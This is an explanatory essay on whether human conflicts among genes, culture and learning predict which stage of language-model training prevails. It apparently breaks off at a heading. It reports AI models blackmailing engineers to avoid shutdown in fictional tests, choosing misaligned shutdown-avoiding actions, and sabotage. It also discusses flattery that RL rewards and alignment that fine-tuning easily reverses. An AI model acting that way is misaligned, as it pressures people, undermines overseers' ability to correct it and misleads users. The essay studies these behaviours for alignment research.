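# Can human conflicts among genes, culture and learning predict which stage of AI training prevails?

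## Human channels, training stages and what "prevail" means

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and produces text of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train these models in several stages, and each stage changes how the model answers. Several influences also shape human behaviour. People inherit drives, learn customs from those around them, and find out for themselves what brings reward or punishment. These influences sometimes conflict, and so can two stages of a model's training. If the human conflicts tend to end in one way, one might expect the conflicts in models to end that way too.

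### The three human channels

A channel is a route by which a person acquires dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act or answer in a certain way across many situations. The three channels are genes, culture and personal learning. Genes give people a liking for sweet food, for example, before anybody has taught them anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) follows Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two founders of the field, in defining culture as any information that can affect behaviour and that people get from others through teaching, imitation and similar routes. In personal learning, a person's own rewards and punishments shape what she does.

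Culture and personal learning overlap. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich distinguishes social learning, which other people influence, from individual learning, which comes from observing the environment or acting on it directly. He accepts that the two are not exclusive. A child whose parents praise her for sharing toys is learning from reward, but her parents' culture determines what they praise.

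Dual inheritance theory holds that human behaviour comes from two interacting systems of inheritance, genetic and cultural. Personal learning is not a third system, because what a person discovers is lost when she dies unless somebody copies it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person receives her genes all at once but picks up cultural traits one after another, so the early ones can affect which later ones she adopts.

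The channels can conflict over the last slice of cake at a dinner. A guest's inherited liking for sugar favours taking it, but her upbringing favours leaving it for somebody else. Her experience with these hosts, who have thanked her every time she finished the food, also favours taking it.

### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, write the quantity that pretraining reduces as

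$$L_{\text{PT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(x_N \mid x_0,\dots,x_{N-1})\right]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the true next token $x_N$, and the average runs over the training text. The product is a base model, which continues text and does little else. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* illustrates this with one everyday line, in which somebody feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base version of a small model treats the line as text to continue, while the version with further training responds as an assistant would.

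Midtraining comes late in building the base model and uses a smaller, selected mix of data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on examples of the answers they want. The formula barely changes:

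$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

In SFT, $x$ is a request and $y$ is a good answer to it. Pretraining and SFT both train the model by imitation, but they differ in what it imitates.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one of them marked as better, and makes the better one more likely. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning (RL) the model produces answers of its own, and training makes the answers with higher scores more likely. The score may come from a check, such as whether a sum is right, or from a reward model, which is a second model that has learned to score answers. When the reward model has learned from human judgments, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits aims that people can judge easily but cannot easily write down as a rule, as the RLHF Book's *An introduction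 to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* points out. Many developers add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from the distribution of answers it started with. Training then raises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{start}})$$

where $r$ is the score, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the distance from the starting distribution and $\beta$ sets the price of that distance.

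SFT, preference optimisation and RL make up post-training. Not every developer uses all three. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, notes that work on reasoning and agents often skips preference optimisation. The stages differ greatly in size. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. Their SFT used 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens over two passes, which is less than one per cent of the tokens in the earlier stages. Their DPO used 270,000 preference pairs, and they did no RL.

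Like the conflict over the cake, a conflict between training stages can be about something ordinary. For example, a user shows a chatbot a dull wedding speech and asks whether it is any good. The SFT examples contained frank criticism, but praise earned higher scores in RL because the people whose judgments trained the reward model liked compliments. The two stages therefore favor incompatible answers.

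### The argument from people to models

The inference from people to models has three premises.

1. When genes, culture and personal learning conflict in people, the outcomes follow a pattern.
2. Each stage of training corresponds to one of these channels.
3. Whatever causes the pattern in people is also present in training.

If all three hold, then in a conflict between stages the stage that corresponds to the winning channel will prevail.

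The prediction depends mostly on the premise about causes, and the better we understand the cause, the less the prediction depends on the correspondence between human channels and training stages. If table manners usually override appetite because other guests are always there to disapprove, a prediction from manners to SFT would fail however closely the two resembled each other, because a finished model has no such guests around it. If manners win because parents repeated them thousands of times, we should examine the number of repetitions in a model's training, and it matters less which stage counts as "culture".

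General searches turn up no published work that states all three premises together, though a more specialised search might. The premises come from different writers. Dual inheritance theorists come closest to the premise about a pattern, since they study how genetic and cultural inheritance affect each other. But their models explain how common a trait becomes in a population. A custom can spread through a whole society while each member still feels the drive it opposes, so a result about populations does not show which influence prevails within one person.

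Some writers support the correspondence more openly. Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Does History Have an End*, calls social learning a "post-training" stage on top of the "pre-training" that evolution supplied, and likens life under social norms to constant RLHF. The essay *On Not Being a Language Model* gives the fullest version, pairing the base model with what a person inherits as a member of the species, fine-tuning with upbringing, and RLHF with moral formation. Anthropic draws a looser parallel in the constitution for its Claude models, where it says that people develop character through their nature, environment and experiences, and Claude through its nature and training. Some other writers instead compare all of training to learning within one lifetime, and others compare it to evolution.

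Claims about a shared cause are rarer. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) claims that values such as trust and reciprocity form when somebody takes part in exchanges, whereas a model in pretraining only observes them. Anthropic warns that values which others merely impose on us are likely to be brittle, and gives this as a reason to seek Claude's agreement with its constitution. Both base a recommendation about models on a belief about people, and neither supplies an experiment at that point to show that the same cause operates in models. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope objects to a similar inference, the forecast that AI will suddenly become far more capable because humans once did. He argues that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. The forecast concerned abilities, not values, but anyone who doubts the argument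 about conflicts could make the same objection.

### Why developers need the answer

Anyone who wants a model to be honest must decide when in training to teach it honesty. *From Model Training to Model Raising* recommends committing to values from the first training token. Getting that policy wrong would waste a lot of computing time. Each full run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor, and their models were small by industry standards.

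Their results also give some reason to doubt that the beginning is the only good place. They measured misalignment by giving the model a dilemma and two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as an action that would help the AI avoid shutdown. When they added documents about well-behaved AIs throughout base training, the model chose the misaligned action in 13.2% of cases after post-training. When they added such documents only in a short extra phase at the end of base training, it did so in 15.2% of cases, with about a tenth as much added text.

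Training stages can differ in the kind of data they use as well as in when they occur. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* tests two ways of training the same traits into Google's Gemini 3 Flash. One uses blog posts, emails and discussion threads that describe a world in which Gemini has the traits, and the other uses chats in which the assistant displays them. The paper calls the document method midtraining, although the starting model had already gone through SFT. A claim that "midtraining" or "SFT" prevails therefore needs to specify whether the term refers to when the training happens or to the form of the text.

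It is also hard to work backwards from a behaviour to the training stage that caused it. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives two main possible explanations. Either post-training rewards accidentally encouraged the behaviour, or the tendency came from pretraining and post-training failed to discourage it. A developer would fix the rewards in the first case and add new training in the second. Anthropic now thinks the second explanation accounts for most of the behaviour.

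### Conflict and mere difference

Two influences conflict when they favour incompatible acts in the same situation. Most of the time, the stages of training differ but don't conflict. *What Broke & Why* attributes a model's knowledge to pretraining, its form to SFT, its taste to preference optimisation and its judgment to RL. When a model presents medical knowledge from pretraining in the tidy format of its SFT examples, its answer reflects two compatible influences.

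To establish that two influences conflict, an experimenter has to know what each would have produced without the other. With a model, she can find out by testing it before and after a training stage, or by training a copy that skips the stage. She can't raise the same child a second time without teaching table manners.

Some apparent conflicts may not be conflicts, because one of the influences does not bear on the situation at all. This is partly true of the blackmail results. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the time of Claude 4, nearly all of the training against harmful behaviour consisted of chats, whereas the test had the model acting by itself with software tools. The paper suggests that the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, including those from science fiction about AIs. To that extent, pretraining acted unopposed rather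 than prevailing over post-training. But post-training did have some influence. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had another name. The blackmail results therefore reflect both a conflict and a gap in what post-training covered, and it would be a mistake to count them entirely as a victory for pretraining.

### Five measures of prevailing

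An influence prevails when it determines the outcome of a conflict on a stated measure. It can prevail on one measure and lose on another, and five measures matter for comparing people with models.

Behaviour in the trained situation is the easiest to observe. An observer can check whether the guest leaves the cake at her parents' table, where she learned to, and whether the model praises the kind of speech that RL rewarded it for praising.

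Behaviour can differ in new situations. The guest may take the last slice at a hotel buffet, where no host goes without. Kutasov and colleagues report that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail test brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. They also trained an experimental model on examples in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of these examples improved its test results as much as about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and led to better results in a broader assessment.

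Persistence is what remains once enforcement or training stops. For the guest, the test is what she does after years of living alone. A model's parameters do not change on their own after training ends, so researchers test persistence by training the model further on something else and looking for rebound, a return towards the earlier disposition. Ji and colleagues formalise this by calling a model elastic if, after alignment on one dataset, a simple operation with a far smaller dataset brings it back to within a fixed distance of where it began. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned base models in one direction for varying numbers of steps and then in reverse. The models quickly returned to their starting performance however long the forward training had lasted.

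An earlier influence can also persist through a later one. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added documents about good AIs chose the bad action in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, their post-training data focused on other kinds of harm, so it opposed the earlier disposition less directly than it might have.

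Residue is a measurable trace of the losing influence while the winner still governs behaviour. For example, the guest leaves the cake uneaten but looks at it twice. A model may give a high probability to the critical word that it does not produce, or may need more computation to reach its answer. Easier reversal also counts as residue, because a habit that a few examples can bring back had not wholly gone.

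Internal representation concerns what happens inside the person or the model before any act. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when the model is about to refuse or criticize. But a model has to represent a harmful request to refuse it, so finding the harmful idea inside the model does not show that the model is disposed to act on it.

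The wedding speech shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose the developers of that chatbot test it on all five and get the following results, which are invented.

| Measure | Observation | What prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Trained situation | The model praises 95 of 100 dull speeches | RL |
| New situations | It names the faults in 90 of 100 weak budget plans | SFT |
| Persistence | After 10,000 further examples of translation, it still praises 92 of 100 dull speeches | RL |
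| Residue | 50 frank examples bring the criticism back; a copy without frankness in its SFT needs 2,000 | RL, but SFT has left a clear trace |
| Internal representation | A probe for coming criticism responds to dull speeches as strongly as before RL | SFT |

A developer who tested only speeches would conclude that RL had prevailed, while a company that relied on the model to check budgets would conclude the opposite. Claims about humans must also specify what is being measured. If culture overrides appetite only in how people behave at meals, the argument supports a prediction about trained situations but not about the other four measures.

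### Suppression, replacement and redirection

A later influence can change behaviour by suppressing, replacing or redirecting an earlier disposition. Suppression leaves the disposition in place but blocks its expression, so the old behaviour returns when the block weakens. Replacement removes the disposition, so the person or model would have to learn it again from scratch. Redirection keeps it active but gives it another object or outlet, as when the guest turns her love of sweet things into baking for her friends.

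Training on near-copies of the blackmail test looks like suppression, since the bad behaviour stopped on that test but continued elsewhere. Another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues is closer to redirection. They trained a base model on fictional stories in which AIs behave well, on the theory that a model playing an AI imitates the AIs in its training texts. If the theory is right, the stories left this tendency intact and changed only the kind of AI the model imitates. A large set of such stories, together with documents about the constitution, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

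Researchers disagree about whether post-training generally replaces earlier dispositions or only suppresses them. Ji and colleagues consider current alignment methods superficial and say that they do not truly penetrate a model's representations. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the view that post-training puts a thin filter over a neutral core, because SFT and RLHF alter the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills. The two positions are partly compatible, since training can alter shared parameters and still leave an old disposition easy to recover.

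Rebound under reverse training is also not enough to prove suppression, because reverse training teaches the old behaviour, and even a model that had lost it completely would learn it again. A better test compares the model with a similar one that never had the disposition. If both need the same number of examples to learn the behaviour, the later stage had replaced the old disposition. If the first model needs far fewer, some of the old disposition was still there.

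## Which influence wins in human conflicts among drives, norms and experience

Human conflicts can help predict which stage of AI training prevails only if they end in some regular way. In five well-known cases, people's feelings seem to have conflicted with a norm, a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. Nobody designed these cases as experiments, and researchers still disagree about what happened in some of them. Laboratory studies of animals and people give clearer results, but they cover much smaller conflicts.

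### Five cases outside the laboratory

When the anthropologist Arthur Wolf began work in northern Taiwan in the late 1950s, nearly half of the women over thirty had been adopted as girls by the parents of the men they later married. These "minor marriages" saved families the cost of dowries and wedding feasts, according to Science News' *Mother and Child Disunion*. But children who grow up together may lose sexual interest in each other, an effect named after the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck. Wolf's *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem* uses household registers for more than 20,000 marriages. Women adopted early had 40% lower fertility than women who met their husbands as adults, and were three times as likely to divorce. Wives who arrived before their first birthday had 185 births per 1,000 years of marriage, against 265 for those who arrived at ten. Interviews about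 551 women also suggested that those who married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have affairs. Critics blame the trauma of adoption or the low status of such marriages. Status alone would not explain why age at adoption mattered, but trauma might, if adoption harmed the youngest girls most.

Israeli kibbutzim, which are rural collectives, used to raise children in same-age groups that ate, bathed and slept in one house. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 married couples and found only 14 in which both spouses came from the same group. He concluded that growing up together had made peers averse to each other. In *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, Shor and Simchai (2009) asked 60 people raised this way what they had felt about their peers. Thirty-two recalled attraction to at least one peer, 26 indifference and two aversion, but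 only three reported full consensual intercourse with a peer. These answers depend on memory, and the interviewers recruited some of the people through personal acquaintance. *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) reviews the later dispute. Hartung's reanalysis found about as many marriages between peers as expected given the other partners available. Lieberman and Lobel surveyed 49 people and found that men were less attracted to the women they had lived with longest, while women showed the opposite pattern.

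Chili burns the mouth, and most mammals avoid it. The psychologist Paul Rozin found that nearly everyone over the age of five or six in a Mexican village liked the burn, according to Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010). The village animals ate chili in household scraps every day, but none preferred it, so exposure alone had not been enough for them. In WNYC's *How Do We Grow To Like The Foods We Once Hated?*, Rozin attributes the difference between people who like chili and people who don't to how much others have pressed or taught them to eat it. People who like chili still feel the burn, and a psychology teaching clip from Macmillan reports Rozin's finding that people most like the pepper just below the one they cannot bear. Human culture may help without being necessary, since Rozin and Keith Kennel also reported acquired preferences for spicy food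 in chimpanzees, though they tested only two, both domesticated.

From 1920 to 1933, the US Constitution banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks. Official figures did not cover illegal drinking, so *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel) estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. It first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60–70% while the ban was still in force. It hardly changed straight after repeal, and regained its old level over the next decade. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that the ban changed consumption only modestly and may have increased it, while *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that the ban cut cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, by about 10–20%. In figures from American Heritage that favour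 the law, annual consumption per American of drinking age fell from 2.60 gallons of pure alcohol in 1906–1910 to 0.97 in 1934. However, the later figure probably misses liquor that people still bought illegally, and it comes from the middle of the Depression, when many had little money for drink.

Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years and then stopped within a single generation, according to UC San Diego's *It takes a village or 10*. Binding hurt the girls and made it hard for them to walk. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) uses the same mechanism to explain why the practice lasted so long and why it ended so quickly. Girls needed bound feet to marry well, so a family that stopped on its own damaged its daughter's prospects, however much her parents hated to see her in pain. Reformers therefore formed associations of parents who pledged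 not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Within such a group, a girl with natural feet could find a husband. Mackie also credits education campaigns and pressure from international opinion.

The table scores the cases on four of the five measures of prevailing. No case clearly tests the fifth, behaviour in new situations.

| Case | Trained situation | Persistence | Residue | Internal state |
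|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor marriage | Custom: the couples marry and have children | Not measured | Fewer births, more divorces, more affairs | Aversion, inferred from behaviour |
| Kibbutz peers | Avoidance: 14 of 2,769 couples | Avoidance continues into adult life | Remembered attraction | Attraction in 32 of 60 people, aversion in 2 |
| Chili | Liking | Liking: adults choose chili freely | The burn remains | People report enjoying the burn |
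| Prohibition | The law at first, drinking to a large extent later | Drinking returns to its old level within about a decade of repeal | Consumption stays below its old level just after repeal | Not measured |
| Foot binding | Custom, for about a thousand years | The custom ends once marriage no longer depends on it | Not measured | Not measured |

The dispute over kibbutz marriages shows how little behaviour can reveal about the influences behind it. Shepher believed that parents and neighbours welcomed marriages between peers, so he saw an evolved aversion prevailing over culture. Shor and Simchai saw the reverse, a social expectation prevailing over attraction. Both accounts predict few marriages between peers. Asking people what they felt could help to decide between the accounts, but Shepher did not do so.

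### Conflicts in the laboratory

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for shows and advertising displays. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they describe tricks that animals learned for food and later performed badly. One pig learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank. After some weeks it began to drop the coins on the way, push them along with its snout and toss them in the air, as pigs do when they root for food. A raccoon that had to put two coins in a container rubbed them together instead, much as raccoons handle their prey. These habits delayed the animals' food, but making the pig hungrier did not stop its rooting. It eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. The Brelands called this instinctive drift.

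In the pig, an evolved disposition clearly prevailed over behavior learned for reward, and it returned while the rewards continued. The case is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the Brelands had trained more than 6,000 animals by then and their article describes striking failures without control groups.

People also have tendencies that can work against reward. They find it easier to act when they might gain something and to hold back when they might lose something. Marc Guitart-Masip and colleagues measured this in *Go and No-Go Learning in Reward and Punishment* (2012). Participants saw one of four patterns and learned by trial and error whether to press a button. For two patterns, the right response could win money, and for the other two, it could avoid a loss. In each pair, one pattern required pressing and the other required not pressing. The right response led to the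 better outcome 80% of the time. Participants were much more successful at learning to press for a win and hold back to avoid a loss than at learning to hold back for a win and press to avoid a loss.

The researchers explained the results with a model in which each response has a weight, and the response with the larger weight is more likely:

$$W(\text{press}) = Q(\text{press}) + g + \pi V$$
$$W(\text{wait}) = Q(\text{wait})$$

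Here $Q$ is the value the participant has learned for a response, $g$ is a general readiness to act, $V$ is the value of the pattern on the screen and $\pi$ is the strength of the bias. Suppose a participant has learned fairly well that waiting wins money for a certain pattern, with $Q(\text{wait}) = 0.6$ and $Q(\text{press}) = 0.1$. If $g = 0.2$, $\pi = 0.5$ and $V = 0.6$, the weight for pressing is $0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6$, the same as for waiting. She therefore chooses at random, although she has learned that waiting wins money. Winning more also raises $V$, which strengthens the bias.

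Experience can still override the bias in this task, but learning is slower and people make more errors. Successful learning also depended on activity in a part of the frontal cortex involved in holding back actions. The study cannot show that the bias is purely genetic, because its participants were adults with years of experience in which acting often brought rewards.

In *Instructional Control of Reinforcement Learning* (2009), Bradley Doll and colleagues asked participants to choose between symbols with different probabilities of reward, and falsely told them that a particular symbol was the best or the worst. The false instruction kept influencing their choices despite feedback that contradicted it. Being told something by another person is a simple form of cultural learning, so culture prevailed over personal experience in this experiment.

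Doll and colleagues considered two mechanisms. In one, the brain learns the true odds but the instruction overrides them at the moment of choice. In the other, the instruction distorts the learning itself, so that outcomes that agree with it count for more and outcomes that contradict it count for less. The second mechanism fitted the choices better. In simplified form, the learner updates her estimate of a symbol's value after each outcome $r$ by

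$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \alpha\,c\,(r - Q)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $c$ depends on whether the outcome agrees with the instruction. Suppose that a symbol wins 40% of the time, but the learner has heard that it is the best, so she gives wins double weight and losses half weight. Her estimate settles around the point where the upward and downward pushes balance:

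$$\frac{0.4 \times 2}{0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.73$$

She would then prefer this symbol to one that really wins 60% of the time.

If the instruction had merely overridden what the participant learned about the true odds, which would be suppression, she could choose correctly as soon as it was withdrawn. If it had distorted her learning, which is closer to replacement, she would have to learn the odds again. But the task was short and its feedback was noisy, so it was reasonable to trust the experimenter for a while. Someone who lost her savings by following false advice would probably abandon it sooner.

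### How a norm that lowers reproduction can spread

A norm can become common even if those who follow it have fewer children, because people also learn norms from adults who are not their parents. A toy calculation shows when this happens. Suppose that followers of a norm are rare and that other people just replace themselves in each generation. Followers have a fraction $s$ fewer children, so $s$ is the reproductive cost. For every child they raise, the norm gains $1 + b$ followers in the next generation, because it also attracts other people's children. The transmission advantage is $b$. From one generation to the next, the number of followers is multiplied by

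$$(1-s)(1+b)$$

and the norm spreads if this exceeds 1.

With a cost of 20% and an advantage of 30%, the product is $0.8 \times 1.3 = 1.04$, so the number of followers grows by 4% per generation and slightly more than doubles in twenty generations. If the advantage is only 20%, the product is 0.96 and the norm dies out. The break-even advantage, $s/(1-s)$, rises faster than the cost, from 25% at a cost of 20% to 100% at a cost of 50%.

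The calculation works only while followers are rare, because $b$ shrinks as the norm spreads and fewer people are left to convert. Conformity can then keep the norm in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd in which people often make mistakes when they copy others but have an exaggerated tendency to adopt whatever is most common. This tendency corrects many of the mistakes, so a common trait remains common.

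The formula has no term for what the followers want, so a norm of early celibacy for some children of each family could spread whether those children felt no sexual desire or struggled with desire every day.

### Contraception and the difference between fitness and drives

Genetic fitness is, roughly, a measure of how many copies of its genes an organism leaves, through its own offspring and the relatives it helps. A drive is something that moves a person to act. Natural selection favoured drives that tended to raise fitness in past environments, but people do not feel fitness itself as a drive. Writers on AI often cite contraception as proof that people have escaped what evolution selected them for, but the example conflates conflict with fitness and conflict with drives.

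A couple who use contraception may satisfy their sexual desire completely while having fewer children than they otherwise would. Their behaviour conflicts with genetic fitness but not with their desire for sex. People may also have evolved desires to have children and care for them. If the couple long for a child but use contraception because their friends expect them to finish their studies first, they act against that desire. Someone who keeps a vow of celibacy while wanting both sex and children acts against both desires. He also lowers his genetic fitness, unless his celibacy helps his relatives reproduce enough to compensate.

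Minor marriage shows that a drive can reduce fitness. If Wolf is right, the aversion between childhood companions evolved because it prevented close relatives from having children together. The adopted girls were not related to their husbands, so the aversion did not have that benefit. It lowered their fertility, while the custom favoured reproduction.

Only conflicts with drives are direct evidence of which disposition prevails. Falling birth rates show that modern life can reduce fitness, but they don't show that culture overrode a biological desire unless we know what people wanted.

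### Enforcement, immediacy and reinterpretation

No fixed ranking of genes, culture and learning fits these results. The pig's evolved food-handling behavior overrode what it had learned through reward, but many of Guitart-Masip's participants learned to act against their bias. Culture led people in a Mexican village to enjoy a burn that animals avoid, but it apparently could not make spouses in rural Taiwan desire each other.

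A weaker generalisation fits these cases better. Norms are good at controlling acts that other people can see and punish, and worse at controlling feelings and private acts. Taiwanese parents could arrange a wedding but could not make the couple attracted to each other. In the kibbutzim, attraction was much more common than sex. Neighbours could see whether a girl's feet were bound, and foot binding lasted for centuries. Eating chili is different because people now do it for pleasure, without enforcement.

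If enforcement decides the outcome, a norm should weaken when enforcement does. Foot binding fits this well, since the pledges removed the penalty for stopping and the custom then ended quickly. The kibbutz interviews fit in part. Half of the 60 people said they had avoided peers, or had not been attracted to them, because they did not want to damage the group. This suggests that expected social consequences can deter people without formal punishment. But 24 people also mentioned having other options, and little interest in each other would keep peers apart even if nobody disapproved.

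Minor marriage shows the limits of enforcement. Wolf stresses that wives had very little power and people regarded divorce as a disaster, yet the couples still had fewer children and more divorces. Prohibition is harder to interpret. Miron suggests that drinkers may have cared little about price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive because it was forbidden, or that prices may have risen little because illegal sellers could cheaply avoid taxes and regulations. He finds some support in the data for the last explanation. Weak enforcement could explain low prices, but not why a ban would make alcohol more attractive.

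Immediate rewards may also have an advantage over distant ones. A drink has its effect within minutes, while a drinker under Prohibition faced at most a small risk of trouble later. The pig could root at once but had to finish its task before it was fed. Foot binding, in which the pain came years before the marriage, is only weak evidence against this advantage, because the girl felt the pain but her parents made the decision, so no one person was weighing pleasure now against benefit later. None of these studies varied the delay while holding everything else constant, so immediacy is a plausible factor with little direct support here.

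Reinterpretation changes what a sensation means to a person. Rozin suggests that the burn of chili becomes enjoyable when people know it will do no lasting harm, and compares it to the fear people feel on a roller coaster while knowing they are safe. If he is right, the sense of danger becomes part of the pleasure, and the norm no longer has to overcome a contrary feeling. That would explain why the liking lasts without enforcement. The experiment by Doll and colleagues shows something similar on a small scale, since the instruction changed how much each win or loss counted.

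There is still little evidence for reinterpretation. Chili eaters receive encouragement, repeated exposure and a reassuring example from their families at the same time, and any of these might be the main reason they choose chili. A better test would give people the same peppers in the same company, tell only half of them that the burn is harmless and fun, and compare how many in each half still chose chili a year later.

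Which influence wins depends on the conditions. Where others can observe an act and penalize it, norms often determine behaviour for as long as the penalties last. The opposing feeling may persist and influence behaviour the norm does not cover. When people come to experience the situation differently, the new behaviour may last without supervision. This pattern is much weaker than a rule that culture beats genes or that drives always return, and it cannot predict anything without information about causes.

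### Famous cases are not a sample

The five cases are well known partly because their outcomes are surprising. Foot binding attracts attention because it lasted so long despite the pain, and Prohibition because it failed so publicly. Few people write about a custom that conflicted with a drive and disappeared after two years. Suppose 100 customs oppose a strong desire, 90 vanish early without a record, and 8 of the remaining 10 last for centuries. A historian studying the recorded ones would conclude that norms win 80% of the time, when the true figure is 8%.

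A count of winners among famous cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often norms prevail. A better method is to choose a class of conflicts first, such as every national ban on a popular drug in the last century, and then record all the outcomes. Experiments have a related problem. Guitart-Masip and colleagues designed a task to make the bias and the reward conflict, so their results cannot show how often the two conflict in daily life.

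How the cases were selected matters less for other conclusions. A single good counterexample can refute the claim that drives always win, no matter how it became famous. Comparisons within a case are also safer because they don't require the case to be typical. Examples are Wolf's finding that fertility in minor marriages rose with the age at adoption, and the rise in drinking during Prohibition.

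### Populations and individuals

A norm can prevail in a population while losing in many of its members. Miron and Zwiebel estimate that drinking in the later years of Prohibition was 60–70% of its pre-Prohibition level. At the midpoint of that range, drinking fell by 35%, which could mean that every drinker cut down by 35%, or that 35% of equally heavy drinkers quit and the others drank as before. In the first case, each drinker's behavior was a compromise between the law and the desire for alcohol. In the second, the law prevailed completely in about a third of drinkers and desire prevailed completely in the rest.

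Foot binding shows how a norm can prevail even when nobody prefers it. If every parent in a village would rather leave a daughter's feet alone but believes that no other family would then accept her as a bride, every girl will have bound feet. Each parent would still abandon the custom as soon as the others agreed to stop. A visitor who only counted bound feet would wrongly conclude that the parents' wishes had changed, when the parents had only failed to coordinate.

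A language model is a single system with one set of parameters, so evidence about individuals is more relevant to it than evidence about whole societies. The evidence about individuals is also the most limited. Guitart-Masip, Doll and their colleagues observed individuals, but in short tasks with little at stake. The kibbutz interviews cover individuals' feelings over many years, but they rely on memories, some of them half a century old. Foot binding and Prohibition involved the longest and most serious conflicts, but the evidence on them is mainly about whole societies. None of these studies followed the same people through years of a serious conflict and measured both what they did and what they wanted.

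## Which training stage corresponds to which human channel

A human pattern cannot predict anything about a model until someone decides what in the model corresponds to genes, culture and personal learning. Writers have done this in at least four ways, which the table simplifies. A model's architecture is the layout of its network, and its learning rule is the procedure that changes its parameters in response to data.

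| Matching | Genes | Culture | Personal learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining as evolution | Pretraining | SFT | RL |
| Pretraining as culture | Choice of architecture and learning rules | Pretraining on human text | Left open, though RL is the obvious candidate |
| Training as one lifetime | Choice of architecture and learning rules | Some unspecified part of training | Some unspecified part of training |
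| Training as evolution | All training | The prompt | The prompt |

### Pretraining as evolution

Evolution and pretraining both come first, and later influences modify what they produce. Samuel Hammond, in the newsletter Second Best, argues that because an unusually large part of human brain development happens outside the womb, social learning could adjust a brain that evolution had already prepared, and do so within a generation. Fine-tuning likewise adjusts a capable base model at a small fraction of the cost of building one.

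The three-part version in the table is tidier than either Hammond's or the one in *On Not Being a Language Model*. Hammond compares social norms to RLHF and has culture cover all of post-training, so his version has only two parts and no separate stage for personal learning. *On Not Being a Language Model* divides post-training, but it matches RLHF with moral formation, which is closer to culture than to learning from one's own experience what is rewarded.

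In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, gives a more practical reason for comparing pretraining to evolution. At OpenAI he worked on an agent meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that presses keys and clicks more or less at random hardly ever earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Today's agents can learn such tasks because they start from a language model. Animals also have a great deal already in place at birth. A zebra, for example, runs after its mother within minutes of being born. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because it is the practical way to reach a starting point from which RL can work.

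But he is cautious about the comparison. Developers train models to imitate documents and do not run anything like evolution, so he calls the models ghosts rather than animals. He also thinks humans use reinforcement learning (RL) mostly for simple motor skills and hardly at all for solving problems. If he is right, much of the RL in current models has no close human counterpart, and the pairing of RL with personal learning is weak too.

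Patel objected that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. He argued that evolution must therefore have found an algorithm that learns during life, whereas pretraining gives a model knowledge. Karpathy accepted much of this, but said that pretraining both stores knowledge and, separately, builds circuits that let the model pick up new patterns from a prompt. Only the circuits resemble what Patel thinks evolution provided. But conflicts between pretraining and later stages are often about manners, opinions and habits picked up from particular kinds of text, and these look more like the stored knowledge.

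### Pretraining as culture

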